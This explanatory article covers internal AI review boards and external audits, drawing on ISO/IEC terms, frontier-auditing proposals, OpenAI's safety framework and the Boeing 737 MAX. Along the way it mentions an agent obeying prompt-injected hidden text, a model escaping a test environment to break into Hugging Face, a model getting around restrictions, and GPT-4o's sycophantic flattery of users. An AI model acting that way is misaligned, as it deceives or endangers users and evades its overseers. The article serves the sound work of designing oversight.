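# Cross-functional reviews and external audits of AI systems

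## What reviews and audits of AI systems are

Reviews and audits are organised ways of judging whether an AI system is safe, fair and secure enough for its job, both before a company releases it and while people use it. In a cross-functional review, several of the company's departments, such as engineering, security, legal and policy, each assess the system before a decision. In an external audit, a qualified body independent of the company examines the system, or the company itself, and states a conclusion that other people can use. Both practices are older than AI, and accountants, aircraft makers and medical device manufacturers have used versions of them for decades.

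Suppose a company is preparing to release an AI agent that can operate a customer's computer. The customer types a request, such as booking a flight and filing the receipt, and the agent reads the screen, moves the pointer, types, opens files and sends messages until it has finished. The agent might permanently delete files, or treat hidden text on a web page as an order from its user. A criminal might use it for fraud, and the company's servers may end up storing images of people's bank statements. Several kinds of people could examine these risks before the launch, and they differ in what they know and what they stand to gain.

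### Who does the checking

The engineers who built the agent check it first. They know which tasks it fails and which safeguards they recently added. Other departments have different expertise. A security team tries to hijack the agent, lawyers read the privacy terms, and a policy team considers which uses the company should forbid. Some companies also have an internal audit unit, which is independent of the teams it checks and reports to the board on whether the company's controls work. A customer, such as a hospital that wants the agent for its billing office, may run its own trials before signing a contract. An outside body that neither sells the agent nor wants to use it can also examine it.

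Standards bodies classify these assessors by their relation to the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, calls an assessment "first-party" when the provider carries it out, "second-party" when someone with a user's interest in the product does, and "third-party" when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The engineers, the other departments and the internal audit unit are all first-party. An outside consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is also first-party, so hiring an outside firm does not by itself make a check independent. The vocabulary also counts regulators who protect consumers as second-party because they represent users, although in everyday speech "third party" often means anyone outside the company.

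### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

People in the field use these four words loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, draws useful distinctions between them.

Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, an evaluator might give the computer-operating agent two hundred errands, plant a hidden instruction on half of the web pages involved, and count how often the agent obeys. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, is one form of evaluation. An evaluation yields a measurement or a description. If the agent obeys three planted instructions in a hundred, someone must still decide what rate is tolerable before the result counts as a pass or a fail.

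Verification means checking whether a specific claim or commitment is true. Suppose the company states that its agent always asks before it spends money. A checker can search the records of past payments for one without a confirmation. A single such payment refutes the claim, while finding none supports it only for the sessions on record. ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A checker would verify the claim that the agent asked before every payment in the March trial, but would validate the claim that it is suitable for a hospital billing office, using evidence that will always involve some guesswork about how the hospital's staff will behave.

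An audit uses both activities. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. An auditor also needs requirements to audit against. ISO/IEC specify that these come before the audit, so that the auditor knows which information to collect. For the agent, the requirements could come from a data-protection law, common industry practice, or the company's own safety framework, which is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a danger threshold is reached.

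The result of an audit can depend on the standard the auditor uses. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system" could pass verification without showing much. They therefore want auditors to judge a company against outside standards as well as its own statements. They also want audits to cover more than the model. For the agent, an auditor might ask who has the authority to stop the launch, or which employees can open customers' screenshots.

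Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an audit gives to people who rely on it. It depends on the evidence behind the audit's conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Two auditors might both report that they found no serious fault in the agent, one after two days with the public product and the other after two months with internal records, staff interviews and unreleased versions. The hospital has much better reason to rely on the second report. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. Accountants have long faced a similar misunderstanding, because the public tends to believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud when the auditor has promised only "reasonable assurance". A hospital manager could easily misread an AI audit in the same way.

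### What "unbiased" can mean

In writing about AI, "bias" usually refers to a fault in the system, such as making more errors on some groups of people than on others. An assessment of a system can also be biased, either because the assessor lacks knowledge or because the assessor gains from a particular answer. Brundage and colleagues give both as reasons why AI companies' assessments of their own systems tend to fall short: developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of what they build, and they judge its safety while competing on speed and market position.

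Honest people can still reach wrong conclusions because they lack knowledge. Suppose the engineers test the agent on their own machines, in English, with programs they use every day. None of them relies on a screen reader, the software that reads a display aloud to blind users, so nobody finds out that the agent keeps switching it off. The solution is to add the missing knowledge through specialists, better test cases or people who live with the problem. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for audits inside companies, recommends including independent domain experts and members of marginalised groups in a system's ethical review for this reason. Developers build their own assumptions into a system, often without noticing, and people with other experience are more likely to spot them.

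Suppose the engineers do know that their agent sometimes obeys planted instructions, but the launch is three weeks away and a competitor has already shipped. They may describe the failure as rare, or settle on a test that rarely triggers it. More expertise will not help much, and could even help them make a more convincing excuse. It helps to give at least part of the judgement to someone who does not profit from the launch, and whose pay and access do not depend on what they conclude.

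Independence and wider expertise address different problems. An independent auditor who reuses the engineers' English-only test cases will overlook the screen reader just as they did, and a highly skilled security team may still soften its report to protect the launch date. People outside the company can also have an interest in the result. A rival firm would gain from a bad result, and a contractor hoping for repeat business would gain from a good one. ISO/IEC therefore define independence, which is freedom from another party's control or authority, separately from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A campaign group that has already called for a ban on the agent may be independent without being impartial.

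Every assessor has a standpoint, and Raji and colleagues reject the idea that audits offer a "view from nowhere". A more modest, achievable standard is that the assessor knows enough to find faults, loses nothing by reporting them, and leaves enough of a record for someone else to check.

### From face analysis to frontier models

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was one of the first outside audits of commercial AI to become widely known. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face in a photograph as male or female, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8 and 34.7 percent, while the highest rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8 percent. Overall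 accuracy of 87.9 to 93.7 percent hid the problem. Existing test sets might have hidden it too. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the two sets examined, so a company could have tested on either in good faith without noticing the problem. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the audit was not entirely the work of outsiders. Buolamwini and Gebru made their set of portraits available for others to use.

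The audit seems to have changed the products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three audited companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, whose products the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for this group. The audited companies might have improved anyway, but the comparison suggests that publicity contributed a good deal. The effect was narrow, however. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft and Amazon had very small gaps between groups on gender classification, a task on which both had by then faced public audits, but large gaps on other tasks.

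Some of the same researchers then considered how a company could audit its own systems. Raji and colleagues (eight of the nine authors worked at Google) pointed out that outside audits usually come after release, when a system may already have hurt people, and that outside auditors see only its outputs. They proposed that a dedicated team of employees follow a product through development, with access to its data and its makers. The team's findings could lead the company to abandon the product. The researchers conceded that such auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit".

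Outside testing of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the best performance available at the time, took shape from 2023. Brundage and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, which reported the model's tests and risks, among the published accounts of such work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States later tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and those who tested a model before its launch seldom had more than a few weeks. The specialised organisations employed perhaps a few hundred people on this work.

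*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposed that outside experts use deep access to non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. It stated that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, did not yet exist.

Those authors have a stake in the idea. Miles Brundage, who led the work, spent seven years at OpenAI, left in October 2024, and later announced a non-profit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Kahn (2026) reported that day, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AVERI would promote external audits and study standards for them, but would not conduct audits itself. It had raised $7.5 million by then. Its funders included Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business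 that writes standards for AI. Employees of both are among the paper's co-authors. Other co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, for SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, and for the product-testing firm UL Solutions. Several of these organisations could expect more work if companies or governments adopted the plan.

A note in the paper adds that, except for Brundage, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, and that no author speaks for an employer. The authors' commercial interest matters more for some parts of the paper than for others. The account of current testing draws partly on direct experience that few other people have, and it openly describes the weaknesses of their own trade. But their case for buying more of that trade's services needs support from people who do not sell them.

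## How several departments review an AI system inside a company

A company's own staff judge an AI system before any outsiders do, and they are usually the people who can still stop it cheaply. Some companies have a standing committee for this, while others pass a document from department to department. Either way, a full review has roughly the same steps: someone registers the project and rates its risk, people gather evidence, the departments assess it separately and then meet, someone decides, and someone checks again after release. The computer-operating agent is again the example.

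### Intake and risk rating

The product team opens the review with a form that describes what the agent can do, who will use it, what data it touches and what has changed since the last version. A reviewer then rates the risk, and the rating determines how much scrutiny follows. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in 2023, eight of them at organisations with a review board. Three said their reviews became stricter as the risk rose. At one financial organisation, low-risk approvals could be nearly instant, while complex ones took two weeks to a month.

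This gives teams a reason to want a low rating. If last year's agent could only read web pages, the team might present the new one, which also deletes files and sends email, as a routine update. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address, including significant agents that only employees use. When it is unclear whether a release is covered, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different functions, decides.

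Ratings can also be wrong when nobody is trying to game them. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model early on can therefore lead a company to skip the monitoring that would have revealed the mistake.

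### Evidence and separate assessments

Engineers and testers then collect evidence. For the agent, this would include the results of the errands with planted instructions, a list of the programs it can open, a map of where the screenshots go, and records from a staff trial. OpenAI divides its evidence between two documents. A Capabilities Report gives test results and anything that affects how to read them. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each one to safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. Anthropic's safety framework has similar reports.

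OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to elicit its abilities. If an agent fails to commit fraud in testing, reviewers have learned only that these testers could not get it to succeed.

Each department then writes its own assessment. The findings below are invented, but each is something one department could easily notice and the others miss.

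| Department | What its people know | What they might find in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | How the system works and which fixes are fragile | The confirmation step before a payment fails when a page loads slowly |
| Security | How attackers work | White text on a white page can make the agent forward a customer's email |
| Legal | Which laws and contracts apply | Some shops forbid automated purchases, so customers could lose their accounts |
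| Privacy | Where personal data goes and who can open it | A debugging tool copies screenshots to a server that nobody listed |
| Policy | Which uses the company should forbid | A landlord could use the agent to reject tenants in bulk |
| Product | What customers really do | After a week, most people click "allow" without reading |
| Domain experts | How work is done in a particular field | A billing clerk knows that sending a claim twice can start a fraud inquiry |

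Review boards choose members to suit their field. Hadley and colleagues describe one health organisation whose board needed at least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and called in others, such as a health equity expert, when a case required them. The two finance boards relied on model risk officers, who consulted data scientists. Some boards with twelve or more members gave each review to a subcommittee of three or four.

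Some of these organisations also had an institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research. None of the interviewees thought such a board was sufficient for AI. Data projects are often exempt from its review, and it does not monitor products over the long term.

### The meeting and the decision

The departments meet to settle questions their written assessments leave unresolved. Security wants to keep every screenshot for ninety days to trace attacks, while privacy wants to delete them within a day. Engineering proposes more confirmation prompts, and product replies that customers already ignore the existing ones. The group might agree to keep screenshots for a week, or longer if a detector flags the session, and to ask for confirmation only before payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

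The group also has to decide what the test results mean in practice. In testing, the agent obeyed three planted instructions in a hundred. If customers run 10,000 sessions a day, and one session in a thousand contains a planted instruction, attackers will hijack about two sessions a week. At a million sessions a day, they will hijack about thirty a day. The rate of one in a thousand is a guess that the security team would have to defend. Still, the reviewers could reasonably accept a small trial and refuse a general launch.

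They can approve the agent, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Here they might approve a trial with a cap of 10,000 sessions a day, require the agent to move deleted files to a recoverable folder, and exclude hospitals until billing clerks have tested it. Each condition needs an owner, a deadline and a way to check it, because without them a conditional approval is little different from an unconditional one.

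At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different terms or stronger protection. It has committed to keeping its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring it down to those levels.

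If the head of security will not sign and the head of product will not accept the cap, the case goes to an executive with authority over both, preferably with both assessments attached. Urgent cases need a quicker route. OpenAI has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, and the group's chair then works directly with the company's leadership.

### Review after release

When OpenAI approves a model, it records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. For the agent, such conditions might be a third hijacked session in one week, a new connection to banking software, or the first hospital customer. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its published risk report. It may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

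OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after they met new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had not caught. Before redeploying the model, the company built new evaluations and gave users better ways to inspect the model's work. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, rather than single actions, and can pause the session if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. A limited release can be a useful part of a review, provided that someone has the authority to withdraw it.

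### Who can stop a release

Two companies could follow all these steps and still differ greatly in how much power their reviewers have. Of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe, five could decide whether a project went ahead. Two of those five were finance boards, which decided by consensus. The other three were health boards, of which one needed a unanimous vote, one needed a majority, and one left the decision to its co-chairs. The remaining three boards, in government, technology and health, did not have this power.

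A unanimity rule would let the privacy officer alone block the agent's release. Under majority voting, product, engineering, legal and policy could outvote security on a question that only security understands. One compromise is to give each department a veto within its own subject. Security could then block the release over the risk of hijacking, but not over the wording of the privacy notice.

The choice of chair also matters, because the chair can often decide when the evidence is sufficient. A product head who has promised a launch date is a poor choice. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and members, and can renew the members' one-year terms. The chair settles any question the group needs settled, but the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or delegate makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation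 so that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for a release. However, members depend on the person whose plans they assess for reappointment, and only the board can stop a chief executive who disagrees with them. The board can do so only if it hears about the disagreement in time, so the reviewers' written records are important.

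It helps if departments write their assessments before the meeting, because people may soften their opinions once a senior person has spoken in favour of launching. Written assessments record each department's original view and can also save time. One of Hadley's interviewees worked at an organisation that had required every developer to present to the board, then switched to written review because the meetings were too hard to schedule.

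OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, within limits for sensitive information. But the framework has no rule for recording members' dissenting opinions. A line such as "security opposes any launch above 10,000 sessions a day" would help the board see where to look, and would protect the head of security if things went wrong.

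People will put such dissent in writing only if they feel safe doing so. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, the three wrote to the company's safety bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and left employees unsure which contacts with outside safety organisations the company allowed. They denied leaking to the press or knowingly exceeding their mandates. This is only their side of the dispute.

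### Stage-by-stage review at OpenAI

A model can do damage before it reaches a pre-launch review, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that a safety review of both the model and its safeguards must be passed before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

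During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. The model trains without internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order.

Before employees can use the model for ordinary work, it has to pass tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. Some tests replay records of past coding work inside the company. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls the start of internal use a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. A review held only at public launch would miss the risks of this earlier access.

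External deployment brings in far more users, some of them malicious. OpenAI runs more evaluations first, publishes the results in a system card, and arranges outside testing for its most capable models. Reviewers also recheck the alerts from internal use. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any of the three stages, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to do so.

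In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external accountability mechanisms among the features that developers' policies share, but notes that each policy is different. Companies that all commit to oversight may still differ on who can block a release, so readers have to check each company's decision rights separately.

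### The three lines and internal audit

Someone also has to check whether the review process works. The "three lines" model, common in finance, separates this job from the others. The first line consists of the teams that own a risk because their work creates it, such as the agent's engineers and product managers. The second line consists of the teams that set limits and oversee the first, such as security, privacy and compliance. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs.

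A cross-functional review brings the first two lines together. Internal auditors should not vote, because they would later have to audit their own decision. They might instead check twenty past launches to see whether each risk rating was right, whether the teams met their conditions, and whether anyone released a product without a review.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what the third line could do at a frontier company and distinguishes three levels of audit. For the agent, a model-level audit would test whether the hijacking tests reflect its real behaviour. A system-level audit would check whether the logs capture every payment and whether former employees can still open screenshots. A governance-level audit would examine who can approve, escalate or override a release.

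Gomez and colleagues judge that model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but are expensive, can delay releases, and go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Governance-level audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer because decision rights change less often. However, the agent's governance could pass an audit while the agent still obeyed planted instructions, so Gomez and colleagues see value in combining the levels.

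The paper also favours pairing a chief audit executive inside the company with outside specialists, so that the company can limit who sees its most sensitive information without relying entirely on its own staff. Deciding how often to audit is harder. The paper cites a pace of one major model release about every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would miss two or three releases between visits, but more frequent audits take more time from the development and safety teams.

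The proposal draws on auditing standards and earlier research and has not been tested at a frontier company. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be difficult in fast-moving firms run by their founders. They also found little evidence, as of December 2025, that assurance at frontier companies covered company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Reporting to the board would at least let internal auditors raise concerns without going through the chief executive, which members of an advisory group may be unable to do.

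### Delay, paperwork and blurred responsibility

People who go through these reviews often complain that they are slow. Seven of the 17 people whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed described a view that AI governance loses money because it slows development. At one health organisation, approval of tools that work with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. That may be reasonable for software that affects patients, but it would be far too long for a change to the agent's menu colours. Risk ratings and early reviews are meant to prevent unnecessary delays. A request from privacy staff to keep screenshots only briefly takes little work to meet at the design stage, but could mean rebuilding the storage system if it comes three weeks before launch.

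Reviews can also turn into paperwork. Two of the eight boards reviewed only documentation, and another reviewed projects only when developers asked. Four interviewees worried that companies could use responsible AI governance for marketing or show. If a team knows its reviewers will read only the documentation, it has a strong incentive to focus on writing good documentation. Reviewers can counter this by running the agent themselves, choosing some of the test cases, and checking after launch that the team has met its conditions.

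The objection about responsibility is harder to answer, because when seven departments approve the agent and it empties a customer's account, each can blame the other six. Four interviewees worked at organisations where one person had the power to approve algorithms. They valued the speed and the clear chain of command but also saw drawbacks, including narrow knowledge, overwork, conflicts of interest and disruption when that person leaves. A company can combine the two approaches by having departments assess the system in writing while one named person decides. OpenAI's formal rules for releases work this way.

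Responsibility can still be unclear at lower levels. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. But a model that uses its hacking skills to escape its monitors and speed up its own development falls under both cybersecurity and self-improvement, so the head of safety has to notice the connection.

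### Whether reviews change decisions

There is little evidence that these reviews change what companies release. Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but they base this on what practitioners told them. The researchers sought people likely to take part in such work, and did not compare products that had gone through a board with products that had not. Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success. Some organisations counted reviews or approvals, which measures activity, and none had a clear threshold for calling a board successful. Two interviewees had mostly anecdotes about the mistakes that reviews caught, and wanted to start tracking them.

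OpenAI offers clearer recent examples of changed plans. Its 2025 framework reserved the "Critical" rating for the most dangerous capabilities and required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold, as Constantin reported. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's first "Critical" rating and announced stronger safeguards.

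The risk rating seems to have had consequences here. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so it is hard to know what effect the rating would have had alone. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so the same company set the threshold, judged the evidence and revised the rules. The public accounts do not show whether the Safety Advisory Group changed anyone's mind.

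Companies could fairly easily collect better evidence of how reviews affect releases. Before each review, they could record what the product team wants to release, then compare it with what the team actually releases. For an AI agent, for example, the record might show that the team requested a general launch and received approval for a trial of 10,000 sessions a day. This comparison would still miss faults that engineers fixed early because they knew a review was coming.

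## Why internal review is not enough

A company can review a system carefully and still release it with a serious fault. Its reviewers may miss the fault, notice it and keep quiet, or speak up and lose the argument. Adding more reviewers from the same company often does little to solve any of these problems.

### Launch dates and the cost of delay

A company can easily estimate the cost of a delay, and it bears that cost at once. A missed flaw may never cause trouble, and if it does, much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost the maker of the computer-operating agent $8 million in lost sales. There is a 5 percent chance that the agent has a flaw that would do $400 million of damage, and the tests would find it. The expected damage is $20 million, so society is much better off if the company does the testing. But if the company would pay only a quarter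 of the damage, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $5 million. It would be $3 million better off launching on time, even if everyone involved is honest and calculates correctly.

An approaching deadline also shifts the burden of proof from the product team to the reviewer. Six months before launch, the product team must show that the agent is ready, but three weeks before, with the advertising already booked, a reviewer who wants more time must show that it is dangerous. A few odd results from a staff trial might justify another test at six months and change nothing at three weeks.

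Companies can set danger thresholds in advance as a safeguard, but they can also revise them when competition gets harder. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near such thresholds. Some had made pausing conditional on what their competitors did.

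### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

Blocking a launch is bad for a reviewer's career, even when the reviewer is right. The accident that the agent would have caused never happens, so colleagues remember only the missed launch date. If the reviewer approves the agent and something goes wrong, the reviewer shares the blame with the six other departments that approved it. The people disappointed by a refusal may also decide the reviewer's next promotion, and reviewers who own company shares gain from a successful launch.

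Written protections for whistleblowers help only if staff trust them. The Future of Life Institute judged the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but reported that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They alleged that the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, and most of the researchers' former colleagues probably cannot either, so some of those colleagues may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

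### Who can halt a release

Reviewers can resist pressure better when they have formal power to stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found this power unclear or weak at several leading companies. At Google DeepMind, it could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. At OpenAI, leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the Index recommended removing that ability. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a deployment decision. Anthropic received the best grade for governance and accountability, a B, while OpenAI received a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus.

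These findings rest on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. A rule that looks unclear from outside may be clear to the staff. The institute also has its own views, and one of its 37 indicators credits companies for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Still, its description of OpenAI matches the company's own framework.

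Removing the override would also have a drawback, because a group that no executive can overrule might block a useful product out of excessive caution. The group would therefore need to answer to someone else, most plausibly the board, and its members would still be employees.

### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this for the 737 MAX.

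Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

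Boeing employees had nearly identified the problem years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the simulator result, although some Boeing employees authorised to represent the agency knew about it.

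The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. This is unusually direct evidence that reviewers feel dependent on their employer. However, it does not show that pressure caused any particular approval, and an anonymous survey at an AI company might give quite different numbers.

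The 737 MAX is also an imperfect example of internal review, because an outside regulator was involved throughout. The committee criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. In 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The case is therefore also evidence that outside review is weak when reviewers rely on the company for their facts. After the crashes, Congress still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to company employees, but it gave the agency more control over who does this work and prohibited company managers from interfering with it.

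### Groupthink and missing expertise

Reviewers can all keep quiet about their doubts even when speaking up wouldn't threaten their careers. In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Later experiments supported only parts of the theory, but the basic mechanism is easy to recognise. Suppose five of the seven departments each have a mild worry about the agent. Each waits for another to raise one, hears nothing, and concludes that the others must have good reasons to be confident, so the group approves the agent even though most of its members had doubts.

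Reviewers who lack the relevant expertise will also approve the system, because the problem never occurs to them, just as none of the agent's engineers thought of screen readers. Encouraging them to speak up will not help. Reviewers from different departments may all have trained at similar companies, and they often rely on the same test results, so they will all miss a fault that those tests cannot detect.

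### Why extra internal reviewers add so little

Suppose three departments each catch 60 percent of serious flaws and miss the other 40 percent. If their misses are independent, 6.4 percent of flaws get past all three. Shared blind spots raise that figure, to as much as 40 percent if all three departments miss the same flaws.

Now suppose that 20 percent of flaws lie in a blind spot that all three departments share. Each department catches 75 percent of the other flaws, so it still catches 60 percent of all flaws. All three miss every flaw in the blind spot and a small share of the others, so the proportion of flaws that get through rises to 21.25 percent.

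| Reviewers | Calculation | Serious flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three departments with independent misses | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 6.4% |
| Three departments with a shared blind spot | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25³ | 21.25% |
| The same three and a fourth internal reviewer with the same blind spot | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25⁴ | about 20.3% |
| The same three and an independent outsider | 0.2125 × 0.4 | 8.5% |

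The fourth internal reviewer is as skilled as the others but hardly helps, because almost all the remaining flaws are in the blind spot they all share. The outsider also catches 60 percent of flaws, but is as likely to catch a flaw inside the blind spot as one outside it.

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends mainly on how large the blind spot is and whether the outsider's misses are independent. If the blind spot contained only 2 percent of flaws, and each department still caught 60 percent overall, 7.7 percent would get past three departments. A fourth insider would reduce that to 4.2 percent and an outsider to 3.1 percent, so the company might reasonably prefer the insider, who is cheaper and easier to arrange. An outsider who trained at the same companies and runs the same tests could have the same blind spot, and would then do no better than the fourth insider. The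 outsider's skill matters less, since with the larger blind spot, an independent outsider who caught just 5 percent of flaws would be slightly more useful than another insider.

A company cannot easily measure its own blind spot. One standard method estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two reviewers' findings, much as ecologists estimate fish populations by marking fish and counting how many they catch again. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 20 of which neither the security nor the privacy department can see. Each department finds 60 flaws, and 45 appear on both lists. The method estimates the total as 60 × 60 / 45, or 80. The company would conclude that its reviewers, who found 75 flaws between them, had found nearly everything, because the estimate leaves out the 20 flaws that neither department can see.

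### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, describes several kinds of review that the update had passed through. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who tried the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for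 some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, yet no test in the release process measured it. The company gave the good test and trial results more weight than a few people's impressions and released the update.

The user trial results were less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as one of the signals for training the update, and its user trials relied on measures such as these same ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the trials could reward the same fault that the training had encouraged.

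The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the restoration took about a day.

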